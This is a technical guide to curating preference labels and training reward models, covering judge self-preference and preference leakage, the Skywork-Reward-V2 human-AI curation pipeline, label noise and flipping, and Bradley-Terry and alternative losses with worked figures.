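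A response gets no credit for merits that the rubric leaves out. *CSPF* (2026) also lists redundant and overlapping criteria among the common faults, which count the same merit twice. Human review can catch some of these problems. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote the rubrics, a model or a set of rules scored the responses, and a person checked each pair. The team kept only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic preference. Filtering training data this way would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove the cases that the automatic scoring got wrong, which are the ones most worth correcting.

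### When the judge is related to the author

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote responses. GPT models scored best on all four aspects, which could reflect better answers, self-preference or both.

One way to measure self-preference is to compare a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions and found self-preference in every judge. Two Qwen judges ranked their own answers above only 30 and 19 percent of competing answers, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower. A judge's win rate for its own answers is therefore not enough to measure self-preference.

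Using a rubric doesn't remove self-preference, which *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found in scores for single criteria. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses one proposed explanation, that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. However, among the outputs most familiar to each judge, self-preference remained clear on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but nearly disappeared on health questions (1.03).

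Keeping the judge's own responses out of the pool may not be enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a less direct route, in which a judge rates a student model trained on data from a model related to the judge. The data generator and the judge can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both can belong to one family, such as GPT.

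The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against one another on two chat tests. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60 percent win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess and the excess calculated the same way for Gemini judging its own student.

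The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student. In the last two rows, other GPT and Gemini models were the judges.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

The effect isn't universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero for both student models tested, at −0.1 and 1.7 percent.

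This study measured how judges rate trained student models. It didn't train any reward models, so its relevance to preference labelling is an inference. In the closest experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs of responses instead of writing answers. After DPO on those labels, the leakage score was only 5.2 percent. A reward model might learn some of its labeller's preferences, and a policy trained with it would then score higher with that judge than with others. It is therefore sensible to test the final policy with people or a judge from another family.

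Prompting the judge to be less biased may not help. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a related model. GPT-4's errors favoured the related model by 17.8 points, and by 18.3 with a debiasing prompt. Adjusting its scores using a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3.

### Choosing between people and models

The clearest advantage of model labels is their low cost, which lets a builder have every pair judged several times in both orders. A model judge also works from the same instructions throughout and doesn't get tired. But extra labels from the same judge don't remove its systematic errors.

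Human labels vary too. In HelpSteer3, labels from Scale AI's workers clustered around "better", while those from Translated's workers clustered around a tie. The contractors' training may explain this, but Translated's workers also had different and possibly easier prompts. Either way, strength ratings from two groups may not mean the same thing.

Wang and colleagues argue that difficult prompts need human specialists, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring them in 2025. Models have since become much stronger, so this argument is now weaker for technical questions than for humour, tact or local custom. A reward model trained on all of HelpSteer3 reached 78.5 percent accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 73.6 percent for one trained from the same 70-billion-parameter model on Skywork's earlier mix of human and model labels. The two datasets also differ in their prompts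 and responses, so these results don't show how much the human labels themselves contributed. The later Skywork ablations, described in the next section, compare human and model labelling more directly.

Neither human labels nor model labels represent the preferences of people in general. About 85 percent of the labellers for HelpSteer3's general prompts were in the United States, Britain or Canada. A model judge's preferences depend on its training data and its developer's choices, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Someone building a reward model can at least recruit human labellers who resemble the intended users.

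Most projects can reasonably have a model judge label the bulk of the pairs, seeing the responses in both orders and using a guideline that people have tested. People should label a random sample from every subject to show where the judge can be trusted. The remaining human labelling is best used on important pairs where the judge's verdict changes with the order, and on subjects where the judge often disagrees with the intended users.

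## Correcting labels at scale with people, judges and a reward model

A small team can check a few thousand pairs a week, but public datasets hold tens of millions, many with unreliable labels. One approach is to use a small human-verified set to guide model judges and a reward model, which then check the rest. The best-documented large pipeline of this kind is Skywork AI's *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), later presented at ICLR as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

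The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, called the collection SynPref-40M, and tried to work out which labels were right. It had first tried sampling new responses to the collected prompts, but lacked the resources to do this at such a scale. The pipeline's lessons therefore apply to curating existing pairs rather than generating new ones. Information requests and coding make up 73 percent of the collection, while creative writing makes up 4 percent and editing 0.4 percent.

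### Stage 1: eight rounds with human checks

Stage 1 covers roughly a million pairs, including all those that people had originally labelled. It begins with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For every pair, language models write notes that give the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge this particular pair. People who checked the notes on 500 pairs accepted 96 percent of the task types and 87 percent of the objectivity labels. Each round then has four steps:

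1. People verify a small set of pairs. They see the notes and can use search engines, have code run and consult leading language models, but they must make the final judgement themselves. They discard pairs they can't decide.
2. The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs that model judges have labelled, and keeps the version that is most accurate on the human-verified pairs.
3. For each human-verified pair, the pipeline retrieves k similar pairs from the unverified pool, comparing embeddings of the prompt and notes.
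4. Several model judges label the retrieved pairs. Their instructions include up to eight similar human-verified pairs as examples. The responses appear in random order, and the pipeline combines repeated verdicts from each judge before combining the judges.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 3 depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the response people chose:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

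where the brackets mean rounding up.

| p | Calculation | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | The reward model is wrong | 8 |
| 0.6 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 1 |

Suppose the reward model gets 20 of 100 human-verified pairs wrong and ranks the other 80 correctly with p above 0.9. The rule retrieves 160 new pairs for the 20 errors and 80 for the 80 successes, so two thirds of the new pairs the judges receive resemble the errors. The rule can only respond to errors the reward model makes on the human-verified set. If that set contains no Portuguese poetry, the reward model can rank Portuguese poems badly for all eight rounds without triggering a retrieval.

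Fewer than 20 annotators worked over about nine months. Together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each pair cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. To save time, language models checked the objective pairs in batches before a person read them.

### Stage 2: tens of millions of pairs without people

Stage 2 handles the remaining public pairs, which started without human labels. The best reward model from Stage 1 scores both responses in each pair. If it gives the labelled winner a p above 0.5, the pipeline accepts the label without using the judges. Otherwise the judges decide, again with similar human-verified pairs as examples. Checking labels against a model's own preferences is called consistency filtering. Its main advantage is that the expensive judges are needed only for disputed pairs.

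The team also trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair only if its label matched the output of this model and of either the main reward model or the judges. About 5 million pairs passed without needing notes or new labels. The final curated set has 26 million pairs.

For example, a prompt might ask how many days February had in 1900, and the dataset might wrongly label "29, because 1900 is divisible by four" as better than "28, because 1900 is not divisible by 400". If the main reward model gives the first response a p of 0.3, the pair goes to the judges, who can correct the label. If p is 0.6, the judges never see the pair, and only the human-only reward model can keep it out of the training data.

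### Reusing rejected pairs with their labels flipped

Swapping the two responses in a pair with a backwards label turns it into a good training pair. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this on Anthropic's human comparisons in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, then averaged the ten differences in reward between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response had the higher average reward. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16 percent of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest average differences, compared with 96 percent of the 500 with the highest.

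Reward models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of the pairs did worse than chance, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved the models. Models trained on the next fifth were about 50 percent accurate. Those pairs are close to ties, so flipping their labels would help little. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set that Wang and colleagues used, so some of the improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4.

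The Skywork results suggest that flipping works only when the filter is good. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an early, 16-million-pair version of the collection. In the rows without human guidance, the filter uses judges and a reward model but no human-verified examples.

| Training data | Before round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Public pairs, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
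| Filter without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filter with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Flipped pairs added four points to the score by the end with human guidance, but without it they lowered the score seven of the nine times the team measured it. Discarding a correct pair by mistake loses one example, whereas flipping it adds a wrong one, so flipping needs a more accurate filter.

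People then checked random samples of the Stage 2 decisions. They agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the two reward models together had kept and 92 percent of the labels the models had flipped. When the team used two of its older reward models as the filter, the agreement rates were 71 and 60 percent. The team doesn't report the sample sizes, and describes its checks of the flipped pool as less than rigorous. If the 86 percent held for the whole curated set, people would dispute about 3.6 million of its 26 million labels.

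### How much the human work added

More public data hardly helped without curation. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs during Stage 2 did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the initial data. Separately, the team trained one reward model on each popular public dataset and one on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9 on average, half a point below the best model trained on a single dataset. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 percent of the early collection, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

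To measure the effect of each part of the method, the team ran smaller experiments on the first round of Stage 1. Adding pairs filtered only by model judges raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while adding human-curated pairs raised it by 2.3 points. When the judges were given similar human-verified pairs as examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with plain model labelling.

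Another experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the guidance notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same people labelled a different subset of pairs under each condition. Before this labelling, reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from labelling without tools may only reflect differences between the subsets. Most of the improvement came with the tools, which included leading language models. These results support careful checking by people with good tools, but they don't show that unaided human judgement is better than a model's.

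A comparison of labelling methods supports the same conclusion. The team relabelled its human-verified pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. People working without language models agreed on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. Model judges alone agreed on 75 and 63 percent, and judges with human curation and retrieved examples agreed on 93 and 84 percent. The test favours this last method, because its examples came from the same annotators and protocol as the original labels.

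The component experiments cover only one round, because each round depends on the earlier ones and the team couldn't repeat the whole process for every variant. The comparison of filters with and without human guidance covers all eight rounds, so it is better evidence that people matter. But it removes the notes, the examples and the direct labels all at once, so it can't show which of them were responsible.

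The judges are also outdated. In the early rounds they included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current models, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole collection. By the end of the project, all its judges together averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about level with the 85.8 of the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The 0.1-point gain from plain model labelling is therefore a poor guide to what a current judge would add. That experiment is worth repeating before hiring annotators, since it takes only a few thousand pairs and two or three training runs.

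### When the filter and the labels share an error

A reward model that filters its own training data can preserve its own mistakes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the reward model misjudges 150 of the pairs, and the filter keeps only pairs where the model agrees with the label. If the two kinds of error are independent, the filter keeps 710 pairs, 30 of them mislabelled, and the error rate falls from 20 to 4 percent. But if all 150 of the reward model's mistakes fall on pairs whose labels are also wrong, the filter keeps 950 pairs, 150 of them mislabelled. The error rate is then still 16 percent, and the next reward model trains on those errors.

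A reward model and the labels it checks are likely to share errors. Models supplied many of the public labels, and a reward model trained on judge-labelled pairs may favour the same long or confident answers as the judges. Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with a noticeable share of the labels in most task categories of the public datasets they examined, and they recommend filtering by reward. Disagreements identify pairs worth checking, but they don't show whether the label or the reward model is wrong, and they miss pairs that both get wrong.

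The problem is worse when the reward model labels its own training data. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on all its own labels does not improve, so it keeps only the labels the model is highly confident in. *ConsistRM* (2026) gives a pair no label when the model's current and past predictions conflict. Both rules remove unstable guesses, but neither would catch a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

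*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated filtering in a simpler setting. A model generates data, a fixed filter accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what remains. For linear regression, the paper proves that the model converges to the filter's estimate of the true parameters, however strict the filter is. If the true value is 10 and the filter's estimate is centred on 9, a model that starts at 6 improves for many rounds, while one that starts at 9.8 gets worse. In experiments with small image and text models, early gains also levelled off or reversed. In Stage 1 of Skywork's pipeline, by contrast, the filter changes and people add new information in every round. Stage 2 has no such source of correction, so running it repeatedly without new human labels would be risky.

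The human-only reward model reduces this danger because it never trains on the judges' labels and so doesn't learn errors from them. In the human check of Stage 2 decisions, the main reward model alone reached 78 percent agreement on kept pairs and 79 percent on flipped ones. The human-only model alone reached 84 and 88 percent, close to the results for the two together, so it apparently accounted for most of the filter's accuracy.

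The human-only model still isn't independent of the rest of the pipeline. Annotators consulted language models and read guidance notes written by language models, so a convincing error in either could end up in a human label. They also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the model was trained on less data about matters of taste.

It also does not remove biases that the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the case where annotators' state while labelling shifts their judgements in a consistent direction. If such a shift raises the probability of choosing one kind of answer from 0.50 to 0.53, a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the labels gives that kind of answer an extra 0.12 points of reward. This hardly matters for one pair, but reinforcement learning can exploit it across thousands of prompts.

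Later tests have found weaknesses in the finished reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used 291 human comparisons in which one answer drew on stored facts about the user. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred that answer 81 percent of the time, while people preferred it 45 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 52.9 percent, slightly below the 55.0 percent from always choosing the other answer. Public preference data probably contain few pairs of this kind, and relabelling existing pairs would not add more. A later section covers *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tests three of the Skywork models for biases.

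Consistency filtering is still common. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used a large Qwen model to evaluate public pairs against written criteria and discarded every pair on which the model's preference contradicted the dataset's label, including any that the model got wrong.

### Correcting the judge's bias during training

An alternative is to keep the judge's labels and correct for their bias during training. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the judge label the human-labelled pairs as well as the rest. This directly estimates how the judge's labels differ from people's.

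Each training step combines three gradients, which are the weight changes that different sets of labels call for. One comes from the human labels, one from the judge's labels on the same pairs, and one from its labels on the much larger remaining set. If the human gradient has weight a, a fraction 1 − a of the judge's bias remains. When judge labels are plentiful, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

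where B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the part of the human gradient's variance that the judge's labels can't predict. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best a is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.91 with 1,000. With few human labels, it is better to accept some bias than to rely on a very noisy correction.

Unlike a consistency filter, this method can detect errors that the judge and the reward model share, provided those errors also occur in the human-labelled pairs. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods when human labels were scarce. Their largest experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model, so the method's value at Skywork's scale is unknown.

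### Dividing the budget

The Skywork team suggests budgeting about $0.50 for each human-verified pair, $0.05 for each pair that guided judges label and $0.01 for each Stage 2 pair. Its example for a $50,000 budget allots $25,000 to 50,000 human-verified pairs and $25,000 to 500,000 judge labels, which leaves nothing for the several million Stage 2 pairs it also includes. At the same prices, $50,000 would cover 50,000 human-verified pairs, 300,000 judge labels and a million Stage 2 pairs. The human verification would take about 20 weeks at the Skywork annotators' pace.

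Some of the human budget should go to pairs that the filter accepted without dispute, because errors shared by the label and the reward model appear only in those pairs. Checking a random sample of 500 would cost at most $350 at the team's prices. The annotators should judge these pairs without seeing the existing label or the models' notes, which may lead them to repeat the same errors.

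## Training the reward model

A reward model usually begins as a fine-tuned language model. As such a model processes text, it computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers) at each token, and its output layer turns that state into a score for every possible next token. Builders replace the output layer with one that returns a single number:

r = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one covers the whole response. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, h has 4,096 entries, so the new layer has just 4,097 parameters. Training normally adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

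### The loss and its gradient

The network scores the two responses in a pair separately. If d = r_chosen − r_rejected, the Bradley-Terry model gives the labelled outcome a probability of p = sigmoid(d). Assuming that the labels are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these p values. Maximising the product is the same as minimising the sum of −log p, so the loss for one pair is

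loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The slope of −log p is −1/p, and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the gradient with respect to d:

−(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p).

Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's, with a strength proportional to 1 − p.

| Pair | d | p | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
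| Ranked correctly | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Mislabelled | −2.2 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

In the mislabelled pair, the model gives the better response a 90 percent chance of winning and the labelled winner 10 percent, so the gradient is nine times as large as for the correctly ranked pair. The gradient keeps growing as the labelled winner's score falls further below the other response's, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores.

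Wrong labels therefore gain influence as training goes on. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the model gives the truly better response the same probability in every pair:

| Probability for the better response | Total gradient from 900 correct labels | Total gradient from 100 wrong labels | Share from wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 450 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 80 | 31 |
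| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 99 | 92 |

At 0.9 the two groups balance. The loss can then fall further only if the network memorises details that identify the mislabelled pairs, which a network with billions of parameters can do.

### What label noise does to the finished model

Random labelling errors shrink reward differences more than they change rankings. If a fraction e of the labels on clear-cut pairs is wrong, the best fit gives the better response a probability p = 1 − e of being preferred, so the reward difference d is log((1 − e)/e). This difference is 2.2 with 10 percent errors and 0.85 with 30 percent, but the better response still gets the higher reward in both cases.

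*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) fits this pattern. Wu flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in Anthropic's human comparisons and trained two small reward models on them. With 10 percent flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average reward difference halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped for an 86-million-parameter model and 33 percent for a 2-billion-parameter one. At 50 percent, best-of-N selection did no better than picking at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising with N. Those scores had become more strongly correlated with length, so they were not random.

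A builder who checks only accuracy could easily miss moderate noise. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that, when fixed, changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found the bug by reading the data, months after release.

More data can help with random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the same scaling trend held when noise had changed a third of 300,000 labels, though it suggests that averaging out the errors may take more comparisons. Wu also found that flipping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest reward differences did far more damage than flipping those on the clearest 30 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that reward models learn little from close pairs.

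Estimates of how much noise a dataset contains vary with the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a standard error-detection program, which flagged 6 percent of UltraFeedback's labels and 39 percent of those in Anthropic's comparisons. The 39 percent figure is probably too high. The sample count suggests that the program treated each response as a separate example. A rejected response to an easy prompt can be better than a chosen response to a hard one, so the program could flag correct labels as errors. Their own method compares each label with those of similar responses and leaves the least consistent labels out of training.

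### Making rewards comparable across prompts

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts have no common zero point. For example, responses to a cookery prompt might score 4 and 3, while responses to a legal prompt might score −1 and −2.

A builder can compare rewards across prompts by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and subtracting their average reward. If the average is 3 for a cookery prompt and −2 for a law prompt, a cookery response that scores 4 and a law response that scores −1 are each one point above average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests subtracting a running mean during training, which keeps rewards near zero. If that mean covers all prompts, however, it shifts the rewards for both prompts equally and leaves the gap between them. *From Approximation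 to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its effect on the policy and its calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, responses it gives a 73 percent chance of winning do win about 73 percent of the time.

### Training settings

An instruction-tuned model is usually a good starting point. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B made a better reward model than either the base version or a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model. The next section covers the RewardBench 2 team's tests of starting models, data mixtures and epochs.

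One epoch, or pass through the data, is the safer default for a large and noisy dataset. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, reports that performance collapsed when its reward model trained on the same data a second time, and attributes this to memorisation. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used two epochs on about 80,000 carefully selected pairs and got the best RewardBench score at the time. A builder can save the model several times during training and keep the version that does best on a clean held-out set.

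Batch sizes vary widely, and the learning rate has to be set to match. Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs, with peak learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a 27-billion-parameter one. At that batch size, two epochs take about 1,280 updates. These values are a reasonable starting point for a search.

Published length limits also differ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 1,024 tokens for its small models and 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The lower limit is too short for many real conversations. In HelpSteer3, the average conversation and response total about 4,300 characters, or roughly 1,100 tokens of English. Cutting off the end of a response also changes which hidden state the reward comes from, so the model scores an answer that stops mid-sentence.

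When data sources differ in quality, their order in training can matter as well as their proportions. Cohere trained first on about 4 million lower-quality examples, relabelled by several reward models, and then on 350,000 higher-quality ones with a batch size of 16 and a much lower learning rate. It moved examples to the first stage if the models' labels contradicted the human labels. *Command A* doesn't compare training in two stages with training on all the examples at once.

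Liu and colleagues instead discarded most of their data. Synthetic pairs from the Magpie family of datasets made up 93 percent of their original 378,000. Cutting the collection to 80,000 raised the 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 92.6 to 93.8. About 5,000 of the training prompts overlapped with RewardBench, but removing them raised the score to 94.3, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. They also found that adding all their adversarial safety pairs harmed general performance more than it improved safety. When they kept only the pairs that an earlier reward model already ranked correctly, safety improved with almost no loss in general performance.

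### Changing the loss

If labellers recorded how strongly they preferred one response to the other, the loss can include that information. The table shows three common ways to do this for a pair labelled "much better" with a current reward difference of 2.

| Loss | Formula | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log sigmoid(d) | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3 | −log sigmoid(d − 3) | 0.73 |
| Scaled by 3 | −3 × log sigmoid(d) | 0.36 |
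| Soft label, q = 0.95 | −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−d) | 0.07 |

A margin keeps the gradient large until the reward difference is well above 3. Scaling the loss has the same effect as including the pair three times. With a soft label q, the gradient is q − p, which reaches zero when p equals q, here at a reward difference of 2.9.

Label smoothing applies one q to every pair. It offers little protection against wrong labels. With q = 0.9, the gradient for the mislabelled pair in the first table falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, while the correctly ranked pair's gradient falls to zero. Label smoothing mainly stops reward differences from growing without limit. Scaling the loss by preference strength makes errors in strong preferences count for more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 1, 3 and 10, so one mislabelled "much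 better" pair counts as much as ten mislabelled "slightly better" ones.

The best-known comparison of losses comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with eight of them:

| Loss | Change from the plain loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | None | 93.8 |
| Temperature | Divides d by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | Gives less weight to pairs with a high p | 93.6 |
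| Focal with penalty | Reduces the weight only once p exceeds 0.5 | 93.4 |
| Hinge | Stops once d reaches a set margin | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Changes the shape of the logarithm | 92.9 |
| Margin MSE | Aims for one exact value of d | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as chosen or rejected | 87.6 |

The plain loss scored highest, but four alternatives were within half a point, which is too close to rank the five from single runs. Cross-entropy did poorly, which is more informative. Classifying responses separately forces the model to score all chosen responses above a fixed threshold, whatever their prompts, and preference labels don't justify that.

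Other comparisons haven't produced a clear winner among the simple variants either. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested three losses on HelpSteer2. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on 80,000 pairs from a mix of public datasets. All the scores are RewardBench averages.

| Loss | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
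| Margin | 91.5 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | not tested | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| NormBT | not tested | 73.6 | 77.0 |

Xie and colleagues show that the size of an update depends on both 1 − p and the distance between the two responses' hidden states. For the output layer, the gradient is exactly 1 − p times the distance. At p = 0.5, a pair with a distance of 10 has a gradient of 5, while a pair with a distance of 2 has a gradient of 1. The second pair might be two programs identical except for one fatal bug. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by the pair's own distance, which makes the two gradients equal.

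NormBT's largest gains were on reasoning, where accuracy rose from 75.4 to 80.7 percent for the Gemma model. It also improved the average score in all four combinations of model and dataset, and a further test showed gains on three harder benchmarks. The method is very easy to try, but the models tested were small, and it gives more weight to pairs of near-identical responses, whose labels are arbitrary.

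Another approach is to learn from the data how large a reward difference each strength label implies. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fit a set of thresholds along with the reward model, so that a reward difference falling between two neighbouring thresholds might correspond to "slightly better". Their main version had the best average in 7 of 12 comparisons with margin, scaled and soft-label losses and two other threshold versions. In a separate test, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss.

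They also report that the average size of an error, measured in reward, fell by 87 percent. Some or all of this drop may have occurred because the penalty on the thresholds made all reward differences smaller.

The plain loss remains a sensible first choice. Scaling is worth testing if several labellers rated each pair and agreed on the strength of the preference. NormBT is worth testing if many pairs differ only in a small but decisive error.

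### Using the same data in other ways

Regression and generative reward models can learn from the same responses. Suppose annotators rated two responses to the blue-sky prompt for helpfulness, giving the Rayleigh explanation a 4 and the vague one a 2.

| Type of reward model | What it trains on | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | The difference between the two rewards, with the Rayleigh explanation labelled as better | One number per response |
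| Regression | Two separate examples, with targets of 4 and 2 | One number per attribute |
| Generative | One prompt containing both responses, with a written analysis and the verdict as the target | An analysis and a verdict |

A regression model minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings, often for several attributes at once, such as correctness and verbosity. Because the targets are absolute, its scores can be compared across prompts, provided the annotators used the scale consistently. A builder can also change how much each attribute counts without retraining. But ratings are coarse. In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal, and regression on those ratings can't learn these preferences.

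HelpSteer2 has both ratings and comparisons for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare the methods fairly. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, regression on all five attributes scored 92.4, and the scaled Bradley-Terry loss scored 92.7. Training first by regression and then with the scaled loss scored 93.7. These scores are so close that the format of the available labels is a better basis for choosing a method. If both kinds of label exist, combining them requires only a second training run.

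Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train both kinds of reward model at once by putting two output layers on one network. The layers can learn from different datasets. On prompts unlike the training data, a separate, larger reward model scored the answers this model selected higher than those an ordinary reward model selected. Using only the Bradley-Terry output worked about as well as averaging both outputs, so training on attribute ratings can improve the network even if the builder later ignores the attribute scores.

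### Reward models that write out their reasoning

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that scalar reward models tend to learn surface patterns because they can't reason about individual cases. A generative reward model can check a calculation step by step before it gives a verdict, but training it to imitate human explanations may not help. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on fewer than 7,000 pairs to write annotators' justifications before its verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 when it gave only the verdict.

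Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, used far more data. Most preference datasets contain no written reasoning, so the team generated it:

1. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 40,500 HelpSteer3 examples with human feedback. Given a prompt, two responses and the label, this model writes an explanation of why the label is right.
2. It wrote several explanations for each of a million labelled pairs. The team kept the one that was likely given the pair but unlikely without it, which penalises generic explanations that would suit any pair.
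3. The team trained a separate reward model to write these explanations and then the verdict, without being given the label.
4. In each of three rounds, this reward model labelled 500,000 new pairs. The team took a majority vote over repeated runs, dropped verdicts with low confidence, had the first model write the explanations, and retrained the reward model on everything so far.
5. They fine-tuned the result on HelpSteer3.

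The table compares it with two simpler reward models that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same labelled data.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, mathematics | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 76.0 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Generative | 79.2 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 89.8 | 81.0 |

The gain over the scalar model was much larger in mathematics than in chat, where GRAM-R² scored 76.0 and the scalar model 70.2. This is consistent with reasoning helping mainly with checkable errors. But GRAM-R² also had 1.5 million extra pairs and explanations from a larger model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Step 2 also carries a risk, because a model trained to justify any label will write a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

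Generative reward models may be less sensitive to random label errors. In *PaTaRM* (2025), a scalar model's accuracy fell steadily as more labels were flipped, reaching chance at 50 percent, while a generative model's accuracy fell much less. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, so any accuracy above chance most likely came from the starting model's existing ability to judge.

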